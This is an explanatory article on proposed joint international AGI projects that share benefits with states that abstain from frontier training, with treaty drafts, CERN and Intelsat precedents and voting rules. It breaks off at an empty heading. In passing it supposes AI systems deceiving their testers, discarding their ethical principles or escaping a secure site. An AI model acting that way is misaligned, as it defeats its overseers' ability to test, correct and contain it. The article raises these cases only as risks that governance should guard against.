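# Joint international AGI projects that offer outsiders a share of the benefits for not building their own

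## The bargain and the problem it is meant to solve

An international AGI project is a programme in which several governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Several proposals for such a project include a bargain with the states outside it. Those states stop training the most capable AI systems, and in return the builders give them money, access to the finished systems, or assurances that nobody will use those systems against them. No government has set up such an arrangement, so the evidence about the bargain consists of draft treaties, historical precedents, simple economic models and published argument.

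*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out a fairly complete version of the bargain, with a draft treaty in plain English. A non-member, meaning a state that neither funds nor governs the project, is in "good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train very large models without the project's permission and has not launched cyber attacks or other aggression against members. A state in good standing gets a fraction of the profits, the right to buy access to some of the models, and promises about its sovereignty. A state that loses this status loses all of these benefits, and the members also shut it out of AI-related trade. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

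### What the members would build and the others would stop

Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. Forethought's strict definition requires a system to do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, and to do them more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. A system that matched every expert but cost ten times an expert's salary to run would meet the looser definition above but not this one. The difference would matter in a treaty. Forethought's draft sets up interim arrangements that last until five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that comes sooner, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived. Forethought's project would eventually also build superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

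Developers train a model by running huge quantities of data through a network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. It needs many specialised chips working together for a long time, so it is the step outsiders have the best chance of noticing. Lawyers and treaty drafters usually define it by a FLOP threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic steps that go into training. Forethought's draft sets the threshold at 10<sup>27</sup>, a billion billion billion, and lets the project change it, because better algorithms reach the same capability in fewer steps.

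Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without repeating the training. For this reason, "access" in these proposals usually means API access rather than a copy of the weights. With API access, a customer sends requests to a model on the owner's machines and receives answers, and the owner can refuse a request or close the account. Sharing income or API access leaves the balance of power roughly where it was, whereas power-sharing, which means handing over votes, vetoes or copies of the weights, changes it.

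### Why states might race

The motive for racing is the fear that a lead of a few months in AGI could widen until no rival could close it. This could happen if AI systems took over all AI research from people and designed their own successors (an intelligence recursion), because each generation might speed up the next. Such a burst of progress is called an intelligence explosion. Forethought's example of what believers in one have in mind is a hundred-thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year and an economy that doubles every year. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that if the explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it.

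Nobody knows whether research feeds back on itself that strongly, but believing that it does is enough to cause a race. A government that thinks the winner will dominate everyone else has reason to hurry, even if it would much prefer that nobody did.

Racing to build AGI is bad for safety. Suppose two states each have a model that shows signs of deceiving its testers, and each could spend four months finding out why. If both wait, neither loses ground, but if only one waits, the other gains four months at what may be the decisive moment. Each therefore has a reason to skip the work, and knows that the other does too. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued early on that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states reluctant to regulate it adequately, and noted that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness.

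The bargain is meant to address this problem in two ways. First, if the joint project has no close competitor, its members can take the four months. Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, and for that reason puts a temporary monopoly near the top of its list of aims. Second, the payments give outside states less reason to race, steal the weights or threaten war. A state that will receive income and protection whoever finishes first has less to fear from finishing second. Ho and colleagues suggested, speculatively, that a technologically strong neutral coalition could similarly make falling behind less harmful.

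A project that leaves out a serious competitor is still in a race, even if it has more countries on its side. Forethought concedes this when it compares a coalition of democracies with a project under the United Nations: the coalition is more feasible but less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". Whether the bargain stops a race therefore depends heavily on which states it asks to abstain.

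### Three parties with different incentives

The leading state, currently the United States, has to agree to share something it might otherwise have had to itself. In exchange, according to Forethought, it would get other countries' money and talent, a first claim on scarce chips, and some protection against any one domestic actor gathering too much power. The money matters because Forethought extrapolates that the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. But joint decision-making could slow the project until competitors overtake it, and more people would have access to its secrets.

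How the leading state weighs these depends on what its politicians expect from AI. If they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or flight did, the main attraction is sharing costs. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will accept much larger costs, and other countries will also be more willing to take extreme measures to get a say. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but it considers the milder belief more probable.

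Allies would join the project, help to fund it and help to govern it. Most of them are not in the race to build AGI and could not win it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) assumes that no middle power can individually match American or Chinese capabilities, though a group of them might preserve some independence. The danger for an ally is that a friendly country will build AGI first and then need nothing from its allies. Forethought calls the worst case "total disempowerment". Some allies still have leverage, because very few countries supply the machines that make advanced chips, and those countries could threaten to withhold them. Allies also have options besides joining. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), Canada has chosen to build up sovereign capacity and to join coalitions issue by issue.

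Then there are the states that the members ask to abstain, and here it helps to keep rivals apart from bystanders. A rival such as China would give up a real programme, along with whatever chance it has of coming first. A country with no frontier developers gives up very little by promising not to train a frontier model, and for that country the benefit share is close to free money. An offer that satisfies a hundred bystanders may be worth almost nothing to the one rival whose abstention would end the race. (Some drafts try to sidestep the difficulty by inviting the rival in. Forethought's encourages China to become a member, though not a founding one, on the presumption that Washington would refuse that.)

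A rival may also see any call for restraint as an attempt to hold it down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry must slow itself down and asking Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China. The Chinese commerce ministry responded with hostility (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). That dispute was about chip controls, not an offer to share benefits, so it only hints at how Beijing would respond to such an offer. But a treaty that bars non-members in good standing from frontier training would go much further than Amodei's requests.

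### Halts, aid and research partnerships

People often discuss the bargain alongside three other ideas, and the differences bear on whether a state would accept.

A halt would stop everyone from building. The fullest example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement that would postpone superintelligence until people know how to manage its dangers, potentially for decades. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) also calls for a prohibition, although Miotti earlier co-wrote MAGIC, a plan for a single international laboratory and a ban on all others. Under the bargain, members keep building while outsiders watch them pull ahead. The payments are meant to compensate outsiders for this inequality, which also makes promises about the future matter much more than they would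 under a halt.

Aid, by contrast, does not require countries to give up building their own AI. Ho and colleagues discuss a body that would bring advanced AI to countries the market serves badly. They compare it with Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which funds innovation and negotiates bulk purchases for low-income countries without making them promise not to produce their own vaccines. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports a similar effort by Current AI, a nonprofit with $400 million committed, to build free public alternatives to the big companies' models. Such aid may do a lot of good, but it gives a government no new reason to stop training models, because the government receives it either way. Ho and colleagues also raise a conditional version that resembles the bargain, in which countries gain access to safe technology as a reward for joining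 a regime that restricts them.

Research partnerships allow countries to continue their own AI projects. In October 2026 seventeen countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a common agenda for government science that covers data access, computing and research integrity (Daws (2026), *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*). The Japanese foreign ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* likewise affirms its signatories' cooperation on minerals, energy and chips. Neither agreement is a plan to build AGI jointly. The label "CERN for AI" is especially confusing because some writers use it for a shared research laboratory that leaves national projects in place, and others use it for a laboratory with a monopoly.

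### Threats as the other route to stability

Sabotage deterrence is an alternative to the bargain, in which a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project to discourage the rival from seeking AI dominance. Its best-known account is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Deterrence tries to make the race impossible to win, rather than bearable to lose as the bargain does. It needs no treaty or payments, and it does not depend on the leading state's goodwill.

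Threats and offers could help or hinder each other. Forethought includes cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and even war among the threats that could push the United States away from a solo project and towards a shared one. But its draft strips good standing from any state that attacks a member, so the same act that might win a country a better offer could lose it the share once the project exists. The underlying difficulty is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot prove now that it will not. A non-member that has given up its own programme may therefore want to keep some power to do damage, as security for what the members owe it.

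It is also unclear whether replacing several projects with one gives an attacker fewer targets or a single better one. A working ban on outside training reduces the number of places where anyone could build AGI, but it also puts the most valuable weights in the world in one organisation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a special division with plans ready for threats of military action and for theft of the weights. Forethought argues that a monopoly should make the weights easier to secure, but that the larger number of participating countries could make security harder.

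### Where things stand in December 2026

The strongest public models come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind. This gap is awkward for the bargain because the United States has something worth sharing, but China is close enough that stopping its own development would be a real sacrifice.

Governments have talked about AI a lot this autumn, mostly about oversight. In September the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), President Trump rejected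 any international scheme to govern AI in the same week.

Days later, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed the launch in November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese text just calls it an AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' wording, which covers an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government has offered the other a share of AI's benefits.

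The companies' proposals also cover only rules. In May, OpenAI backed a US-led governance body with China as a member (The Express Tribune, 2026). At the G7 summit in June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules. The meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

No joint AGI project exists, and recent news shows no government preparing one. The idea of a European "CERN for AI" is still being discussed. *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* (Kettmaier, 2026) treats it more as a founding act for Europe than as a research centre. The actual CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has more modest plans. In October it signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build a model trained on billions of simulated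 particle collisions (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*).

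## Designs modelled on CERN: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory founded in 1954 that 25 countries now fund and govern together. According to Chatham House, Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbied European governments for it after the Second World War. CERN doesn't stop others from doing physics, so a "CERN for AI" involves the bargain only if it would also stop everyone else from building advanced AI.

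### How CERN works

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation does pure research into high-energy particles. It may not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Each member state has one vote on the governing council. Most decisions need a simple majority, budgets and new programmes need two-thirds, and admitting a new member usually needs a unanimous vote.

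CERN's members pay according to their national income. For 2026, CERN has set Germany's contribution at 252 million Swiss francs, a fifth of the total of 1.23 billion, and Estonia's at 2.1 million. Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, but each has one vote. This probably works partly because members have little to fight over, since CERN has no commercial product to divide and returns any surplus left when a programme closes to the participating states in proportion to what they paid in.

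An AGI project would differ from CERN in both its cost and the value of its product. The trillion-dollar training run that Forethought expects by the end of the decade would cost several hundred times CERN's yearly contributions, and its product could be worth far more than it cost. A government that paid a fifth of the cost might not accept having the same voting power as Estonia.

The convention also requires CERN's laboratories to cooperate with national laboratories in the member states and to avoid duplicating their work, which presupposes that the national laboratories keep operating. Countries that want a looser connection with CERN pay for it. India, an associate member, owes 18.9 million francs for 2026. Under the bargain, the project would instead pay the countries outside it.

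### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) is the best-known plan to combine a CERN-like laboratory with a ban. It proposes a treaty organisation that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The paper defines this organisation as exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported.

The MAGIC proposal cites CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, as precedents for exclusivity because they keep control of a technology by concentrating it in one place. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since other countries lack a Large Hadron Collider mainly because colliders are very expensive and only physicists need one. Several companies can already pay for frontier training runs and expect to profit from them. MAGIC would therefore need a legal monopoly, which makes it closer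 to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, than to CERN.

The legal monopoly would take the form of a moratorium. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size, and would check that other members did the same. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in Forethought's draft, and would lower this limit as algorithms improved. They also describe a variant in which national regulators would monitor runs above one threshold and prohibit runs above a higher one. Narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection would remain legal. Members would also refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that had not signed, or had signed and then cheated.

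Researchers at the laboratory would begin with models as capable as the best existing ones (GPT-4 in 2023) and look for designs that people could understand and keep within limits. They would have to prove those designs safe before slowly building more capable ones. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

Unlike CERN, MAGIC would keep its research secret. Its computers would stay off the internet, its scientists' work would be compartmentalised, and they would risk prison for breaking their non-disclosure agreements. Even researchers from member countries would see results only after vetting. Hausenloy and colleagues have a good reason for this secrecy. If MAGIC found a way to get the same capability out of a much smaller model, anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable.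 Publishing safety research the way CERN publishes its results could therefore speed up the AI development that the moratorium is meant to prevent.

The need for secrecy is also a reason to involve states at all. A RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

On collective support, the plan has no voting rule or scale of contributions, which are the matters that CERN's convention sets out in most detail.

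### What is left for a state that does not sign

MAGIC would distribute its benefits among signatories. A state that refused to sign would have no claim to a share and would lose its supply of advanced chips. It would benefit from any reduction in global risk whether or not it cooperated. Forethought's draft would still pay such a state if it stopped frontier training.

In practice, MAGIC and Forethought's plan are closer than this suggests. Hausenloy and colleagues want every country to be able to join MAGIC, but they worry that wide membership would endanger security. They therefore propose "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". They expect countries to sign even without access to the research, because they would gain economic benefits and a safer world. A country that signs on those terms stops training, receives a share and has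 no part in the laboratory's work, so it looks a lot like one of Forethought's non-members in good standing. However, MAGIC has no way for a country to abstain and receive a share without signing.

A bystander that refused to sign would lose its chips, so most would probably sign. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion the project, in which case China would be a member and help run it. They propose no separate offer for China if it stays out as a rival.

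The value of the share is also unclear. The first products would probably be scientific results like those of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures. These are easy to share, because a country can use a new medicine's formula without leaving less for others. If the laboratory later developed safe general-purpose systems, these could automate a large part of the economy, and members would have to divide the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues call for an equitable division but do not say how to calculate it.

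Those profits might never come, because a laboratory that stops whenever it cannot prove safety could stop for decades. Such stops are desirable for safety, but each signatory gives up its own programme on the first day in return for income that they may delay indefinitely.

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not discuss whether the plan is politically feasible or what laws would enforce the ban. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries with most of the world's advanced AI development would first pass national moratoria, and that these would lead to a treaty. One of their precedents is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But industry had a substitute for chlorofluorocarbons, and no single organisation kept the right to make them. The protocol is therefore decent evidence that states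 can agree to a worldwide ban, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a ban with one permanent exception.

### Which later plans require anyone to stop

Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, has since moved towards a ban without a laboratory. Miotti helped to draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would prohibit AI development above a set amount of computing, and was the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024. The first measures in *A Narrow Path* are intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the ban from collapsing, and scientists would lay the foundations for powerful AI under human control only after that. The plan still includes a joint laboratory, called GUARD. One reader described the core idea as a Manhattan Project for intelligence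 with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD raise money by selling stock and API subscriptions.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) no longer includes a laboratory. It proposes only a prohibition, which the participating countries would back with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the treaty who tried to build superintelligence. With no joint project, there is no revenue to share, so the benefit a country gets for abstaining is that the others abstain too.

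The draft halt agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentioned earlier, works the same way. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement prohibits training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the figure MAGIC suggested, and exempts no laboratory. Signatories would not have to enforce the prohibition on outsiders, but they would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to enforce it.

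Other plans keep both the laboratory and the ban. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility for all frontier training, alongside an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import large numbers of chips, and the facility would share its models with others under the inspectorate's supervision. Chip access is also a key incentive in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which sets out several possible institutions, including a US-led partnership of allies. Unlike a share of future profits, chips are useful to a country immediately. But a country could also use them for a secret training run, so a project that provides chips has to monitor how they are used.

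The European plans do not call for other projects to stop. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes an EU-backed laboratory that would spend €30–35 billion over three years and aim to compete. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that matching the leading companies by 2026 would have taken about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The plan does include benefit-sharing, but the *CERN for AI press release*, issued under CFG's former name, ICFG, limits it to participating governments and businesses, which makes it a return on investment.

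Two professors of AI, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, want a centre closer to the original CERN. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their case for one well-funded centre with CERN's independence and stability. *The European Commission is playing with words* says the Commission's own "CERN for AI" initiatives fall far short of that. A successful European laboratory would add a competitor to the race. The "AI Safety Project" that Ho and colleagues modelled on CERN would give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models, without adding a competitor or restricting developers.

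Two proposals fit this category less clearly. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project. This would presumably end some separate projects by absorbing them, without a ban. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage concedes that the idea has a low "policy readiness level" and thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and states. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked about something similar. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. According to a newsletter quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he answered "I think so" and spoke of a long-held dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close.

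The plans with support in Brussels do not require anyone to stop, and those that do come mostly from researchers and campaigners. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a forum post from mid-2026, makes the same complaint from a safety perspective. Its author thinks a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would help, but that the companies' heads have too much ego to accept it. A new laboratory that tries to catch up is politically realistic, in the author's view, but would probably do little for safety. The author would prefer governments to agree on red lines and then create an inspectorate to check them. This criticism seems right about the European plans, but it does not count against a joint project that starts with the companies already in the lead. The post is also right, however, that merging those companies would be much harder than founding a new institution.

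### Would the exempt laboratory be any safer?

Even if the ban works, the one remaining laboratory is still trying to build systems that nobody knows how to control. David Wood's *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024) compares a single authorised developer with a pause for everyone and prefers the pause, largely for this reason. Even a careful team with no competitors might build an AI that discards the ethical principles they tried to give it, or that escapes from a supposedly secure site. Miotti now explains the danger by pointing out that engineers do not write these systems line by line and that the trained systems are opaque even to their developers. This explanation applies to any builder, including the joint laboratory.

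The usual reply is that a laboratory without rivals can take its time. It can also choose safer designs even though they are likely to be slower to develop and less capable at first, a disadvantage that Hausenloy and colleagues call a "safety tax".

A monopoly could also reduce risk simply by leaving fewer developers who might lose control of a dangerous system. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing control. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. A single laboratory that was no more careful than any of the five would reduce that to 10%. But if all five use similar methods and would fail for the same reason, they will tend to fail together, and going from five to one will reduce the risk much less.

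How slowly the monopoly can safely go depends on how long the ban lasts, which is a problem for the reply. As Wood presents it, the case for having a laboratory at all is that a pause cannot last. Better hardware and software will spread the ability to train dangerous models until somebody reckless has it, so a carefully chosen group should get there first. But if the ban is going to fail in five years, the group is in a race again, this time to finish before the ban ends. The world could instead wait and do the safety research without exempting anyone if the ban could hold for fifty years. The exempt laboratory makes most sense if the ban will last long enough to finish the safety work but not much longer, or if the benefits of having AGI sooner are worth some extra risk.

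The members of a monopoly also have to want to go slowly, but they will have spent enormous sums, and the countries promised a share will be waiting for their money. MAGIC's rule about stopping is a good one, but without a voting rule it is unclear who would invoke it against those interests.

Wood would begin with a pause on superintelligence only, and would switch to a single laboratory if scientists became much better at predicting what a new AI system can do before anyone turns it on. The United States and China would both have to take part. Wood keeps the benefit share by guaranteeing countries that gave up some of their AI ambitions a portion of the wealth created by "passive" AIs, systems that remain below superintelligence. There might be less to divide than if a joint project built superintelligence and kept control of it, but the payments could start sooner and would not depend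 on the riskiest part of the plan going well.

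## Designs modelled on Intelsat: a jointly owned enterprise with weighted votes

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built a global network of communications satellites in the 1960s and ran it for decades. Its member states owned it much as shareholders own a company, and countries that used the network more had more votes. Intelsat's largest funder accepted these terms. It would be hard to persuade a government paying for most of an AGI project to accept CERN's system, which gives Germany and Estonia one vote each.

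The main account of Intelsat's lessons for AI is Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. MacAskill later wrote the draft treaty discussed in earlier sections, and based it on Intelsat.

### Why the leader chose to share

In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the country could win, and a global satellite network was one of the suggestions he accepted. The telephone company AT&T was already planning its own network. But most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve poorer countries, where Washington wanted influence. In August 1962 Congress set up Comsat, a private company with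 three presidential appointees on its board of fifteen, to build a global system with other nations.

The United States chose a shared system without its allies forcing it to. According to Forethought, it committed itself before consulting them and before it had a serious plan for how the system would work. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but realised they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get.

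Intelsat shows that a country with a commanding lead can prefer to share it. The United States did so because it wanted a propaganda victory, which imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled, and because it needed those countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory. The leader in AGI would need an equally good reason to share, and goodwill abroad may not be enough when the technology could decide which countries dominate others.

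Governments negotiated the first agreements quickly and signed them in August 1964, two years after Congress acted. The United States kept the United Nations out because it expected the Soviet Union to stall and poorer countries to demand one vote each. The Europeans bargained as a bloc, and the Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. To postpone whatever they could not settle, the negotiators called the terms "interim" and promised to work out definitive ones later.

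### The voting rules of 1964 and 1973

Under the 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member had a quota that set its share of the estimated $200 million cost, its share of the ownership and its number of votes. The negotiators based quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic and also counted long domestic calls, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii. Forethought puts the resulting American share at 60.1%.

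The governing committee tried to reach unanimity and usually did. If it failed, a simple majority of votes decided ordinary matters, so the United States could win any such vote alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, including the type of satellite, the budget, the charges to users and the placing of contracts. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points, which meant 72.6% in total. The other members together had only 39.9%, so they could not pass any of these decisions without the United States. But the United States also needed votes from European governments, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, which left it at least four points short.

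European governments could use this power to delay decisions, but often not to block them. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. The three non-European allies together held exactly 8.5 points, which was enough to meet it.

New members received their votes from the existing ones, whose quotas shrank in proportion. The agreement limited newcomers to a combined 17%, and Forethought says that this kept the American share from ever falling below 50.5%. (The two figures do not quite match, since a 17% reduction would take 60.1% down to 49.9%. The starting share would have to be nearer 61%.)

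The definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and were much less favourable to the United States. Comsat lost the management of the system in a transition that lasted until 1979. According to *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency JAXA's copy of the new voting rules, no member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other members divided any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. With 40%, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority, but on a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule it, so it needed three other governors on its side to block a decision.

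The US government had expected its share of the votes to shrink and wanted to control the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite. AT&T had been working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. The government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations that poorer countries could afford. Intelsat chose geostationary satellites before the US share of the votes shrank.

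### How long the monopoly lasted

Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intersputnik's founding agreement bases cooperation on respect for the sovereignty and independence of states, in contrast to Intelsat, which weighted votes by telephone traffic.

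Other competitors did Intelsat more damage. Countries set up domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and in the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over ordinary telephone calls. Competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too. The Cold War had also ended, so the United States cared less about using satellites to win people over. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

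Intelsat's members made something like the promise to abstain. Under the interim agreements, they committed to a single global system and could not set up regional ones. European governments gave up little by agreeing, because they could not yet have built a competitor. The definitive agreements then created a procedure for approving separate systems, and regional competitors appeared as the technology spread. Members seem to have held back for about as long as they were unable to compete. That is a discouraging precedent for asking China to stop, since it already has developers close to the frontier.

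Intelsat could also ignore the one rival that never made an agreement with it, a small Soviet satellite network, because it took only a few customers and some prestige. Members of an AGI consortium could not ignore a small outside project in the same way, because it might steal the consortium's methods or lose control of a dangerous system.

### Where the comparison with AGI is weak

Forethought argues that some of the differences between satellites and AGI make the Intelsat model more suitable for AGI. The first is market size. It puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could in principle do every kind of work. With that much to divide, a country might accept a tiny percentage. This is convincing for a government that mainly wants income, but one that fears domination will care about its share relative to everyone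 else's, which a larger total doesn't improve.

Military use is a bigger obstacle. Armed forces built their own classified satellite networks, which left the commercial one free for sharing. Even so, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from the military systems. Military and commercial uses of AGI may not be separable in this way, because a model that can run a company's logistics can probably run an army's. Forethought suggests giving a small core of founders full access to the technology and everyone else less. Intelsat gave all its members free access to inventions and technical data, which was one of its main attractions. An AGI project that followed Forethought's suggestion would have to withhold such access from most members.

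The United States also depends on its allies more than it did in 1964, when it needed ground stations and agreement on radio frequencies but no foreign technology. Today TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that nobody else can supply. This dependence strengthens the allies' position and gives Washington more reason to want an agreement. It might also slow the talks, because Intelsat's founders agreed so quickly partly because the Europeans had no leverage.

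Governments also start further behind in AI than they did in satellites. They developed much of the early satellite technology, and the American government controlled every available launcher, whereas private companies lead AI and own nearly all the specialised chips.

The most worrying difference from Intelsat is that the American lead in AGI might grow over time. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans could accept poor interim terms because they expected to be stronger when the time came to renegotiate, and they were. Forethought notes that if the lead in AGI grew, the United States would be less willing to trade later influence for early control. An interim agreement could also hurt its allies. The draft treaty puts off the definitive terms until as late as five years after AGI arrives. By then the project may have all the chips it needs and AI systems may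 be doing the work of foreign researchers, which would leave the allies with very little to offer in the renegotiation.

### The draft treaty of 2026

Forethought's draft names nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The draft adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan matters more to that industry than any of these four, but the draft leaves it out to make Chinese membership more likely. Taiwan could buy in later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories.

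The draft gives the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, and the project sells the remaining 23% in stages to new members, which can be governments, companies or individuals. The founders invest in proportion to their shares. The 10% is presumably free to its recipients, in which case the holders of the other 90% would have to cover the whole cost, and the United States would pay 52/90 of it, or about 58%. For the trillion-dollar training run that MacAskill expects by the end of the decade, the United States would pay about $578 billion and the other founders together about $167 billion.

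The draft does not divide the 15% among the eight. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would own around 0.2%, well short of the 1% of investment that earns a board seat. The draft also has no rule for founders who cannot keep up with rising costs. Under Intelsat's rule, no member had to pay for cost overruns, but others could pay in its place and take over part of its quota. If an AGI project did the same, each larger training run could shift votes towards the richest member.

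The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the research, much as Intelsat bought satellites from contractors, and it would own the resulting models. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development, but the aim is to get so far ahead that the project can slow down when it matters, especially once AI systems can do much of the safety research. However, a tenfold increase could mean spending $10 trillion, and the plan works only if the members do slow down after spending it.

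Members could still train large models outside the project if the project gave permission and could check that those models were not learning to automate AI research. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States.

The draft is also designed to keep any one country from taking the finished system. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. One suggested method is Shamir's secret sharing. To require six founders out of nine, the project would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the decryption key, and give each founder a different point on its curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five points are compatible with every possible key, so five founders who pooled their points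 would learn nothing about it.

This protects stored weights well, but it may not protect a model in use, because computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run it. A government that seized a working data centre might find the decrypted weights in memory, unless the hardware prevented that.

MacAskill does not plan to take this work further and, according to a footnote in Forethought's draft, is now less confident in the whole idea. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Both would weaken the case for a joint project.

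### Counting the votes

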